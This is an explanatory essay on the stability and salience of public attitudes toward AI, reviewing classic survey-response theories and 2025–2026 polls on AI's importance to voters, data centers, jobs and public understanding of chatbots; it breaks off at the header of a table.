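# Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence: how unstable they are, how little they matter to people, and what they can tell those who set AI behavior

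## What it means for an opinion to be unstable or of low salience

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are ordinary people's views of AI systems, the companies that build them and the laws that should govern them. Researchers learn about these attitudes mostly from surveys, in which a polling firm or university asks a sample of the population a fixed list of questions and reports the share that gave each answer. Governments commission such surveys while drafting AI laws, and some AI developers have asked members of the public directly how their chatbots should behave.

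Anyone who uses a survey to decide how an AI should behave needs to know whether the answers reflect lasting opinions. Suppose 62% of a sample agree that a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice. They may have held that view before the interview and may still hold it next year. Or they may have said whatever came to mind, or picked an option to be polite. A developer can reasonably rely on the result in the first case, but much less so in the others. The argument that unstable public opinion should give way to the judgment of people who know more, which is an argument for *epistocracy*, also depends on which case is common.

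Political scientists have debated this since the 1960s, mostly using American data on subjects like school desegregation and foreign aid. Their arguments apply almost unchanged to opinions about AI, though the data are old.

### The terms

*Raw opinion* is the answer people give without briefing, discussion or time to reflect, as when a pollster calls someone at dinner and asks whether AI companies should need a license. *Deliberated opinion* is the answer people give after balanced information and organized discussion. The same person might give one after a weekend of hearing engineers and lawyers argue about licensing and talking it over with a dozen strangers.

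*Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds and affects their choices, whichever side they take. It is easily confused with stability, but an opinion can have one without the other. A voter who tells pollsters for ten years that she wants strict AI laws, but never votes on that basis, has a stable opinion of low salience. Her neighbor may worry about AI every day but change his mind every week about what should be done, so the issue is salient to him even though his opinion is unstable. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to rate or rank issues. These ratings may not be reliable, because tests of whether voters give extra weight to the issues they call important have had mixed results.

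A *wording effect* is a difference in answers caused by wording the same question differently, as when more people agree that the government should "oversee" AI than that it should "regulate" it. A *framing effect* comes from stressing one aspect of an issue over another. For example, one version of a question about AI laws might first mention tumors that AI helps doctors find, while another first mentions lost jobs. A *response-format effect* comes from the way people give their answer. They may give one number for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe on a slider and another in an empty text box. Researchers detect all three effects with a *split-sample experiment*, in which random groups of respondents get different versions of the question. Because the groups are random, a difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the version.

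### Answers with no opinion behind them

The oldest and most pessimistic account of unstable answers is *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by coin toss.

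Converse interviewed people three times, and their second answers predicted their third no better than their first answers did. If people had been changing their minds, the second answers would have been the better guide. He could find only one believable process that fits this pattern, in which some people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers at random. In that case, the thirteen in twenty who took the same side twice were six people with fixed views and seven of the other fourteen, who matched by luck. Converse later called the random answers *non-attitudes*, meaning answers to a survey question from people who had no opinion on the matter beforehand.

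He tested this "black and white" model on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. He chose that question because it was abstract and because little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The model fit the answers almost perfectly, and he estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on the question. The model fit his other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

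Converse linked the stability of opinions to their salience. He described the electorate as many small "issue publics", each attentive to its own controversy and mostly indifferent to the rest. In his interviews, people who had brought up a subject unprompted gave far steadier answers on it, close to the stability of party loyalty. He took this as evidence that badly written questions were not to blame for unstable answers, an objection critics would later raise. He argued that a bad question should work badly for everybody, and these questions worked well for people who cared about the subject.

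It's a good reply, but it doesn't settle the matter, since people who follow a subject may find it easier to fit their view to a vague question. His other comparison is weaker. He estimated that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would keep the same position over two years, but he inferred this from roll-call votes, not repeated interviews. Legislators cast those votes in public and have to defend them, which gives them a reason to stay consistent that anonymous survey respondents don't have.

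### Answers from whatever comes to mind

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) begins with the instability of people's survey answers. When interviewers asked the same Americans two policy questions twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman thought it was wrong to compare these answers to coin tosses, because people plainly had things to say.

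Their theory has three assumptions. Most people have reasons for favoring each side of most issues, which the theory calls *considerations*. They answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what they have thought about recently. People who have thought hard about the issue average over many considerations, while those rushing through a long interview may think of only one.

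One teacher in their data, for example, wanted more government services and spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers were sincere and had reasons behind them, but the teacher took the same question to be about schools in May and about the size of government in June.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey of 457 people, 360 of whom were interviewed again a month later. Some respondents answered each policy question and then described what had gone through their minds, while others had to talk about the ideas in the question before answering. In the first group, 36% to 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue, compared with roughly 75% in the second.

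People whose remarks conflicted were less likely to repeat their answers. When all of a person's after-the-fact remarks across both interviews pointed the same way, the chance of a repeated answer was 87% to 96%. When the remarks were evenly split, it was 50% to 59%, though only seven to eleven people fell into that group on each issue. People who have just given an answer may well produce reasons to match it, which would inflate the pattern. The stop-and-think version mostly avoids that problem and shows a weaker relation, with 73% to 88% stability among people with the most consistent remarks and 54% to 63% among those with the most conflicting ones. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker relation to errors in classifying the remarks, and they have some evidence for this.

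The conflict a person showed within a single interview barely predicted whether their answer would change. The teacher, for instance, was not torn on either day. So a pollster can't find the unstable answers by asking people how sure they feel.

The theory also explains why an earlier question can push answers in one direction, which Converse's coin-tossing model does not. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. This shift makes sense if many people disliked communism and also believed in fair play, but thought about fair play only after hearing the question about American reporters.

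*Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller 1990) found that a change of frame moved support in only two of the four issue areas it tested. Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, extended the theory and argued that people get their considerations mainly from political elites. In a later essay, he acknowledged that this model overlooks some attitudes that elites find harder to shape.

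### Steady attitudes behind bad questions

The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that Converse had blamed the public for the faults of the questionnaire. On this view, people's attitudes are largely stable, but their answers change because survey questions are vague and people have trouble fitting their views to the options offered. *Measurement error* is the part of an answer that comes from the question or the moment rather than from the respondent's attitude.

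The model is short enough to write out. Call a person's attitude *a* and the answer at interview *t* *x*:

$$x_t = a + e_t$$

where *e* is the error, fresh at each interview and unrelated to the attitude. The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from attitudes:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.5 and nobody's attitude changes between the two interviews. The two sets of answers share only *a*, which makes up half the variation in each, so the correlation between them is 0.5. A reader who took that figure at face value would wrongly conclude that people had changed their minds a great deal.

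The remedy is to ask several questions about the same thing and average them. Let attitudes and errors each have a variance of 1, which gives the reliability of 0.5. The attitude is the same in all eight of a person's answers, so averaging leaves its variance at 1. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance falls to 1/8. The reliability of the average is then 1/(1 + 1/8), or about 0.89. The general rule for *k* questions, each with reliability *r*, is the Spearman-Brown formula:

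$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) applied this reasoning to American policy opinion in *The Strength of Issues*. They averaged each person's answers to many questions within a broad area and found preferences much steadier than single questions suggest.

The formula assumes that all eight questions measure the same attitude and that their errors are independent. Real questionnaires often violate these assumptions. If all eight questions take the form "do you agree that...", a respondent who tends to agree with anything will bias all eight answers in the same direction, and averaging will not remove the bias. An average of eight AI questions may also measure general wariness of AI very well but still not help a developer with the one question that prompted the survey, such as whether a chatbot should talk about suicide with a teenager.

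Estimates of reliability vary. Zaller and Feldman report that error usually makes up half or more of the variation in answers to attitude questions, while *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* reports averages of 76% valid variation and 23% random error. If a question is equally reliable both times it is asked, the observed correlation equals its reliability multiplied by the correlation between the attitudes themselves. Suppose a survey interviews the same people about AI twice and finds a correlation of 0.45. We can't tell how much their attitudes changed without knowing the question's reliability. If it is 0.5, the underlying attitudes correlate at 0.9 and have barely changed. If it is 0.76, they correlate at about 0.6, and quite a lot of people have changed position.

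Zaller and Feldman object that "error" in this model is just a name for unexplained variation. Their own theory explains that variation and reproduces the measurement-error pattern. If 80% of a person's considerations favor one side, and she answers each time from a single consideration drawn at random, she will take that side 80% of the time over many interviews. She therefore has a stable leaning, yet any two of her answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Twenty people like her would produce about fourteen matching pairs of answers, close to the thirteen that Converse found.

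Converse's famous figure therefore fits both his account and his critics'. Across two interviews, six people with fixed views and fourteen coin-tossers would give, on average, thirteen matching answers out of twenty. So would twenty people who each have a leaning and follow it about 77% of the time. If opinion on the question splits evenly, a third interview doesn't help, because 47.5% of either population would give the same answer all three times. After four interviews the figures would be 39% and 36%, which are hard to distinguish in an ordinary sample. The difference becomes clear only over many interviews. After ten, 30% of Converse's population would have given the same answer every time, compared with 8% of the other, but Converse had only three interviews. Even though the two models can be told apart with fewer interviews when opinion is lopsided, his near-perfect fit is still weaker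 evidence for coin-tossing than it looks.

### The Metallic Metals Act

Achen's model fits worst where no attitude can exist. In 1947 Sam Gill, the research director of a marketing firm, reported in the trade magazine *Tide* that he had asked Americans about a fictitious law, the Metallic Metals Act. They could call it a good move for the United States, a good thing that should be left to the individual states, all right for foreign countries but not to be required at home, or of no value at all. Seventy percent chose one of these answers.

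Converse's account easily explains why people give opinions on an act they have never heard of. Zaller's can explain it too, since these people may still have feelings about states' rights or foreign countries, which the answer options would bring to mind. Measurement error can't explain the answers, because these people had no attitude toward the act to measure.

Gill's study is poorly documented, however. In his article, Gill did not report the size or make-up of his sample, or how hard the interviewers pressed for an answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two specialists in survey questions, looked for records of the study in 1981, found none, and concluded that it was an anecdote. Their own experiments showed that opinions on unfamiliar subjects are a real source of error, but a smaller one than Gill's figure suggests. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati estimated that 20%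 to 40% of Americans will offer an opinion on a made-up subject. Most people, then, will admit that they don't know, and the Metallic Metals Act is best used only as an illustration.

For people answering a phone survey, some questions about AI are almost like questions about a fictitious issue. Many respondents, for example, will never have considered whether a chatbot should obey the business that deploys it or the customer who is typing.

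### What to expect from AI polls

None of the three accounts attributes unstable answers mainly to people changing their minds. They differ over what underlies the changing answers, so they lead to different expectations about public attitudes toward AI.

If Converse is right, the instability is concentrated in particular people. Those who follow AI should give nearly the same answers a year later, while the rest should repeat their earlier answers little more often than chance would predict. If the survey offers an explicit "no opinion" option, a large part of the sample should choose it. Asking more questions won't help with those who still answer at random, since the average of eight random answers contains no more information about their views than a single one.

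Under Zaller and Feldman's theory, opinions about AI should move in predictable directions. A question about medical uses of AI, placed just before a question about regulation, should weaken the demand for regulation, and a week of headlines about an AI accident should strengthen it. Well-informed people should be affected too, since Zaller and Feldman cite evidence that question design sways all types of respondents. The most easily swayed should be people who have good reasons on both sides, which for AI may be nearly everyone who has used it.

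If Achen is right, answers to any single question about AI should look erratic, but averages across many questions should hold steady. A new wording may change the share of people who say they are worried, but those who were most worried under the old wording should still be the most worried. This is the most hopeful of the three accounts for anyone who wants to consult the public, because better questionnaires would solve much of the problem.

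The accounts can all be partly true, each for different questions. People may have a settled feeling about whether AI is frightening in general, but they probably don't have one about how a model should weigh two conflicting instructions.

### Steady totals, unsteady people

The totals that newspapers report can stay nearly the same even when many individuals change their answers. In one of the 1980 questions that Zaller and Feldman reprint, about 44% of respondents wanted to cut government services in January and about 41% did in June, but only about half gave the same answer both times. The totals barely changed because people's shifts in different directions mostly cancelled out.

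Defenders of polls are only partly right that random errors cancel and leave the real balance of opinion visible, because people who answer at random pull the result toward 50%. Suppose 60% of the public have a view on some AI rule and favor it by four to one, while the other 40% answer by tossing a coin. The poll will show about 68% in favor (48 points from the people with views and 20 from the coin-tossers), even though 80% of people with an opinion favor the rule. It will show about 68% again next month, but that steadiness is no evidence that the 40% have an opinion.

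Poll totals can also change when most people's opinions don't. If 100 people in 1,000 switch from expecting good of AI to expecting harm, and nobody switches the other way, the share expecting harm rises by ten points while the other 900 people think what they thought before. If everyone becomes more worried by the same small amount, the share above a given level of worry can jump, even though each person keeps the same place relative to the others and the correlation between the two interviews is perfect. A total can even shift when nobody changes their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views become old enough to be polled.

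A *trend survey* puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. It can show that the population's answers have changed, but not which people changed their minds, or whether anyone did. A *panel survey* returns to the same people. It costs more and loses respondents between rounds, and those who stay may start paying attention to AI because researchers keep asking them about it. But if 62% of people want a cautious chatbot in both spring and autumn, only a panel survey can show whether they are the same people.

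## Polls on how much AI matters to people

How important AI seems to American voters depends heavily on how a pollster asks. From September 8 to 13, 2026, about two months before the congressional midterms, the New York Times and Siena University asked more than 1,500 voters which one issue mattered most to their vote. Eleven named AI or data centers, the large computing complexes that run AI systems. The count comes from an article by Nate Cohn, who analyzes polls for the Times, which El País published in Spanish as *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*.

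In October, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to rate 16 issues one at a time, and 44% called AI very important to their vote. AI came eleventh, far behind the economy (84%) but almost level with abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%). In a poll the same month by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living (AP, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). In the CNN Voter Poll of people who voted in the November election, 23% called AI and data centers crucial to their choice and another 33% called them a major factor.

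AI mattered to fewer than 1% of voters in one poll and to 56% in another. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, though some people may have changed their minds over those eight weeks.

### One answer or sixteen

A voter asked to name only the most important issue may care a good deal about AI and still say "prices". Cohn himself calls "most important" a demanding standard. In May 2026, 1% of voters in competitive congressional districts chose AI from a list of issues, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). Taxes and housing also got 1% each, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care about an issue.

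Even the leading issue gets a much larger share when people can give more than one answer. Morris reported in *Poll* (2026) that 38% of Americans named prices as the country's single most important problem in September, while 59% put prices in their top three.

When voters rate issues one at a time, they don't have to choose between them, so they can call both AI and healthcare very important. Pew's 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. Gallup (2018) found a similar pattern before an earlier midterm election, when majorities rated 11 of 12 issues extremely or very important. The exception was the investigation into Russian involvement in the 2016 election, at 45%.

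The wording of the top answer on the scale also affects the results. In October 2026, 84% of the voters Pew surveyed called the economy "very important", but only 50% of the voters Gallup interviewed that month called it "extremely important", according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. If Pew had used Gallup's label, its figure for AI would probably have been well below 44%.

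Competition between issues doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 44% who called AI very important each had eight such issues and picked one of them at random as the most important, AI would get about 5% on a single-choice question. With twelve such issues each, it would get nearly 4%. The Times/Siena figure was under 1%. The two polls were a month apart and interviewed different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI usually ranks near the bottom of the list even for voters who call it very important.

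### Answers in people's own words

The voters Navigator polled saw AI on a list. In an *open question*, people answer in their own words, with no list to remind them. Gallup has used an open question for about 90 years to ask Americans to name the country's most important problem. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the answers show which considerations come to mind without help.

Gallup sorts the answers into categories, and the one closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In July 2026, less than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer in that category (Gallup, 2026). Answers counted even if respondents didn't give them first. Some respondents named several problems, so the July percentages add up to 133%.

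The category measures concern about AI only roughly. Someone who answers "my electric bill" because of a nearby data center would presumably be counted under energy or prices, and people who complain about phones or social media may be counted under technology. The true share thinking of AI could therefore be a little higher or lower than half a percent, but a great many answers would have to be misclassified for AI to be a major issue.

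When people could choose only one issue, Navigator's list didn't produce a much higher figure for AI than Gallup's open question did. Reminding people of AI by listing it therefore seems to make little difference on its own. Most of the jump to 44% probably comes from letting people call many issues important.

Pollsters can also ask an open question and accept several answers. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked Americans to name up to five issues for the government to work on in the coming year. AP's *These are Americans' biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025) reports that about four in ten mentioned healthcare and about a third the cost of living. Accepting several answers gives an issue like AI a fairer chance than accepting only one, while people still have to think of it themselves.

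### What the figures are good for

Single-choice figures are useful to a campaign manager with money for only one television advertisement, because they show which issues people put first. But they are a poor way to track an issue that few people choose. If 20 voters named AI in the next Times/Siena poll, up from 11, a newspaper could report that concern about AI had nearly doubled, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

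Ratings of individual issues are better for comparing issues or groups of voters than for estimating how many people care about an issue. Even these comparisons need some care, because one group may give higher ratings to most issues. In Pew's poll, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. But Democratic voters rated most issues higher, and their average across all 16 issues was 13 points above the Republican one, so only about 7 points of the 20-point gap on AI could be specific to AI. Saad noted in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) that Democrats also attached more importance than Republicans to most issues in Gallup's October poll.

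Answers to AP-NORC's October question about demand for laws can help a legislator decide what to work on, but they are weaker evidence of what could make the legislator lose an election.

An issue looks most important to voters when pollsters ask about it alone and whether a candidate's position on it would sway their vote. In a Quinnipiac University poll before the midterms, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favors stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. It is easy to agree because the question doesn't ask voters to weigh AI against anything else. On a real ballot, the same candidate would also have a party and a position on prices.

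### Voters without a preferred party

The Times/Siena poll also contains a less direct sign of how settled opinion is than people's own ratings of AI's importance. Asked which party they trusted more on AI and data centers, 42% of voters chose the Republicans and 40% the Democrats. The other 18% chose neither, compared with 3% on immigration. Cohn thinks 82% is a low share to choose a party in such a polarized country.

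News coverage of the result focused on which party was ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a small Republican edge. But the parties were at 42% and 40%, and with a sample of about 1,500, the margin of error on that gap is nearly five points, so we can't tell from the poll which party voters trusted more. The difference between 82% and 97%, however, is far too large to be chance.

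Cohn found that uncertainty was still relatively high among voters who were almost certain to turn out and those who regularly vote in primaries. This suggests that the missing 18% are not all people who ignore politics, although Converse's account of the public might imply that they are. Cohn's explanation is that people may not know what they think about AI, or may not know what the parties think.

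*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, provides some evidence for the second explanation. In the poll, 29% were not sure whether they approved of President Trump's handling of AI policy, while only 2% were unsure about his performance overall. Just 11% were unsure whether they themselves put safety or innovation first in AI, and 76% chose safety. But 32% were unsure which of the two Trump put first.

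This doesn't show that they had thought about the priority before. "Safety" is easy to agree with, and people can choose it without having considered what they would give up for it. But their uncertainty about politicians may be reasonable. Neither party had a unified position on whether or how the federal government should regulate AI, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), so a voter could follow the subject closely and still decline to say which party would handle it better. The missing 18% are a sign that AI is not yet an established partisan issue, and only weak evidence that those people have no views on AI.

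### Data centers, jobs and the behavior of models

When polls include AI in a list of issues, the ratings are hard to interpret because people can be thinking of very different things. One voter may be thinking of a data center near her house, another of losing his job, and a third of a chatbot giving her son dangerous advice.

Opinion on data centers looks the most developed. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% of Americans were strongly opposed. In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of voters opposed local data centers. In the Times/Siena poll, 61% opposed building data centers, as did 47% of Republicans and nearly 80% of voters under 30. More than half of the opponents preferred limits to an outright ban.

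Many voters also judge politicians by their support for data centers. In Pew's October poll, 61% said they disliked leaders who support building data centers nearby, while 8% liked this in a leader. The other 31% said they neither liked nor disliked it, as did 42% of Republican voters. Even with that neutral option available, 43% of all voters chose the strongest one, "dislike a lot". An opinion that strong, about a building that could be built near the voter's home, is less likely to be a non-attitude than most answers about AI.

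Opponents of data centers mostly objected to the buildings' effects. Nearly a third of the opponents in the Times/Siena poll mentioned climate or the environment. WSHU also reports concerns about noise and energy use. Infobae says higher electricity prices are one reason data centers became an early source of conflict, and that Democrats and Republicans have joined to block them in dozens of states and towns. But 18% of the opponents in the poll distrusted AI in general and gave no specific reason.

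Job loss is another concern that would affect people personally. In Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. That is a large rise for one year, but most workers still did not report the worry, and the question was about technology in general, not just AI.

These pollsters paid much less attention to how AI models should behave. The Times and Siena did not ask about AI safety, although researchers were warning at the time that the technology might threaten human survival. Voters may therefore seem uninterested partly because they were not asked. Quinnipiac's question about guardrails is closer to the subject, but it concerns the laws a candidate supports, not how a chatbot should treat its users.

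Poll questions that combine subjects are even harder to interpret. A person angry about a new substation and a person afraid of losing control of AI can both say that "AI and data centers" were crucial to their vote. The two concerns overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose having a data center in their community. But the poll answer doesn't show which concern led to it, so a developer can't use the 56% in the CNN poll to measure how much people care about how its models behave.

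### How low is "low salience" after the election?

The share of people who name AI as their top concern has hardly changed. Gallup's technology category never rose above 1% in the nine readings that ended in July 2026, or in an older stretch of the series. The Times/Siena result in September fits the pattern. Cohn warned that this result might soon be out of date, because AI safety had become a prominent political subject in the ten days since the Times and Siena had finalized the questionnaire.

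The most common concerns in other countries are also closer to daily life. The economy, work, governance and safety were the top answers to an open question asked in 107 countries and areas for Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026). On average 23% of adults named the economy, more than twice as many as named any of the others, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek report on the study. The interviews ran from March to October 2025, before the events that brought AI into the American campaign.

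AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of respondents in the United States named politics and government as the top issue. By late 2026 there was also a war with Iran, which respondents could name instead of AI. In a year with fewer pressing issues, the same amount of worry about AI might place it higher in polls where each person names only one issue.

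In April 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought AI and data centers would be among the three most important issues for midterm voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. They were about right about which issues would rank highest. But CBS News reports from its exit polls that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. The CBS result may not be independent support for CNN's 56%, since American networks have often shared their election interviews. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas also made data centers a central part of winning campaigns.

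The gap between Pew's 44% and CNN's 56% doesn't show that AI became more important in the last weeks of the campaign. CNN's item included data centers, and its two answers, "crucial" and "major factor", may well take less concern to choose than "very important". Early results from the CNN Voter Poll were also provisional. According to iefimerida's *Δημοσκόπηση CNN* (2026), the poll combines interviews at polling places with tens of thousands from the preceding weeks, and CNN later adjusts the figures to the official results.

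Even a real rise in how important people consider AI might not last if it followed a period of alarming news. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of American voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote, the same share as for the economy. Four months later, after Congress had passed a gun law, Gallup (2022) found that the figure had fallen by 17 points.

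The exit polls also give some idea of how much an issue that voters call "a major factor" affects their votes. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but Democrats were more opposed to begin with, so this does not show that the issue changed votes. CBS News reports that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

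## Tests of what people know and what they picture as AI

People can call AI very important to their vote without knowing how it works. Pollsters have asked people whether they have heard of AI and how well they think they understand it, and have tested them with factual questions. The same public can look well informed on one of these measures and ignorant on another.

Almost all American adults have heard of AI. In February 2026, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26% in December 2022, and another 48% said a little, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, write that 96% of adults say they "know at least a little about AI". But Pew asked how much people had heard or read, not how much they knew, and someone who has only seen the term in many headlines can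 truthfully answer "a lot".

People claim less when they rate their own knowledge. In a poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, most said they had a basic understanding or working knowledge of AI, but few claimed to know more. Pew asked about skill and found that 18% of adults felt extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, though people can use chatbots well without understanding how they work.

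Few people seem to read much about AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analyzed a month of web browsing by 900 adults. About six in ten visited a search page with an AI-written summary, but visits to pages that dealt with AI in any depth were rare.

### Right and wrong answers

Early quizzes mostly tested whether people could recognize AI in familiar places. In December 2022, Pew gave Americans six questions about everyday products such as fitness trackers and spam filters, and three in ten got all six right. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that 16% of American adults passed another early test, which asked true-or-false questions about what AI can do and where companies use it.

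More recent tests cover how chatbots work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyzes the published data. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 39% knew that chatbots learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for them and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

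The survey also included a question about what a chatbot does when it responds. The best answer, which 28% chose, was that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

If everyone had guessed blindly, each of the four options would have drawn about 25% of the answers, so the 28% who were right are hardly more than chance would produce. But 45% chose the database, which suggests that many people imagine a chatbot as a kind of search engine. Some may have chosen that answer on the spot because it sounded plausible, but others probably believe it firmly enough to repeat it next year, unlike the people in Converse's account who answer as if tossing a coin.

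Some of the wrong answers are partly right, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and developers train them in part on example answers that people wrote. A respondent who knew this might have chosen the database or the typed answers for good reasons.

When the survey asked about AI "hallucinations", 51% knew that the word refers to a chatbot making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but a person may have caught a chatbot inventing a train time without having heard the term.

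Pew's February survey suggests that many people are wary of chatbots' accuracy without knowing the term "hallucination." Among adults who don't use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and another 30% gave it as a minor one. In the Searchlight data, only 52% of non-users knew what a hallucination is. However, these were different samples six months apart, and people who dislike chatbots may agree with any complaint about them.

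### Worse than guessing

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a similar question in late 2024. Respondents chose between three descriptions of systems like ChatGPT: very large models that predict patterns, models that have developed intelligence by replicating how the human brain works, or models that follow an elaborate set of rules. There was no "don't know" option, and a right answer earned 50 cents if the computer picked that question for payment. Only 24% chose the right answer, prediction, whereas a third would have done so by guessing at random.

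A score below chance means the wrong options were more attractive than the right one. The brain option may have appealed most to people who knew a little, because engineers call the software behind these systems "neural networks". People who had heard that phrase could therefore do worse on the question than people who knew nothing about AI.

Battiston and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. Only about 12% came within five of the correct figure, and most guessed too high. This is weak evidence that people are ignorant about AI, since few people have any use for the number. The paper also calls respondents "overly pessimistic" because 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years, but nobody could know in 2024 whether that forecast was right.

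When the survey asked for a number, 66% of people predicted fewer jobs and 24% predicted more. The survey then asked them to describe in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs, and 29% said they didn't know or wrote something the researchers couldn't classify. Since 90% had predicted a rise or fall in jobs, at least about a fifth of the sample must have done so without expressing a clear view in writing. Some of them may have disliked typing, but a few of the numbers probably reflected non-attitudes.

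### Do people who use chatbots know more about them?

Chatbot users score better on some questions but not on others. In the Searchlight data, 27% of regular users knew that a chatbot predicts words, compared with 28% of the whole sample, and 44% of regular users believed the database explanation. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% to 49%), but chance could easily produce a gap that small.

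Frequent AI users, college graduates and younger people did better when asked how AI learns to write. These groups overlap, so the frequent users' advantage may come from their age or education.

Using chatbots teaches people little about how they work, probably because a reply looks the same on the screen whether the chatbot retrieved a sentence or composed it. About half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, according to Pew, but these results give little reason to expect that wider use alone will teach the public how chatbots work.

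### Political speeches and people who know little

If ignorance makes opinions unstable, people who know little about AI should be easier to sway. Battiston and colleagues could test this because they asked their knowledge questions before running an experiment. Randomly assigned groups read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician. One speech promised higher productivity and new jobs, another warned of job losses and gains for "tech tycoons", and a balanced one combined the two. A comparison group read no speech.

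In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The warning raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The reactions of people who knew little about AI did not differ significantly from those of the rest. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorant people are especially easy to sway, because the "low knowledge" group contained about two-thirds of the sample and a real difference between groups is easy to miss when the effects are this small.

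People's earlier views mattered more. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had written something pessimistic about AI and jobs. The warning raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had written something optimistic. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this, because an argument should affect an answer most when the person didn't already have it in mind.

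The speeches did not make people more willing to act. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% signed. Willingness to sign was 3 percentage points lower among people who had read the optimistic speech and 3.5 points lower among those who had read the balanced one, while the warning made no clear difference.

A couple of months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining effect on their policy views. That sample was probably large enough to detect the warning's effect if it had lasted in full, but not the smaller effects. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had collapsed. The experiment also can't show what people would think if they knew more about AI, because the speeches contained predictions and promises rather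 than lessons on how it works.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

People's answers also depend on what they take "AI" to mean. When Pew asked in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. Only 1% named something medical, and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would learn little from a general question about AI, because hardly anyone thinks of medical uses first.

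People pictured AI differently before ChatGPT. In 2018, AI policy researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed 2,000 American adults a list of ten technologies and asked random groups which of these used artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. The table gives the shares for seven of the ten, from the *Topline questionnaire* published by GovAI, an AI policy research center.

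| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
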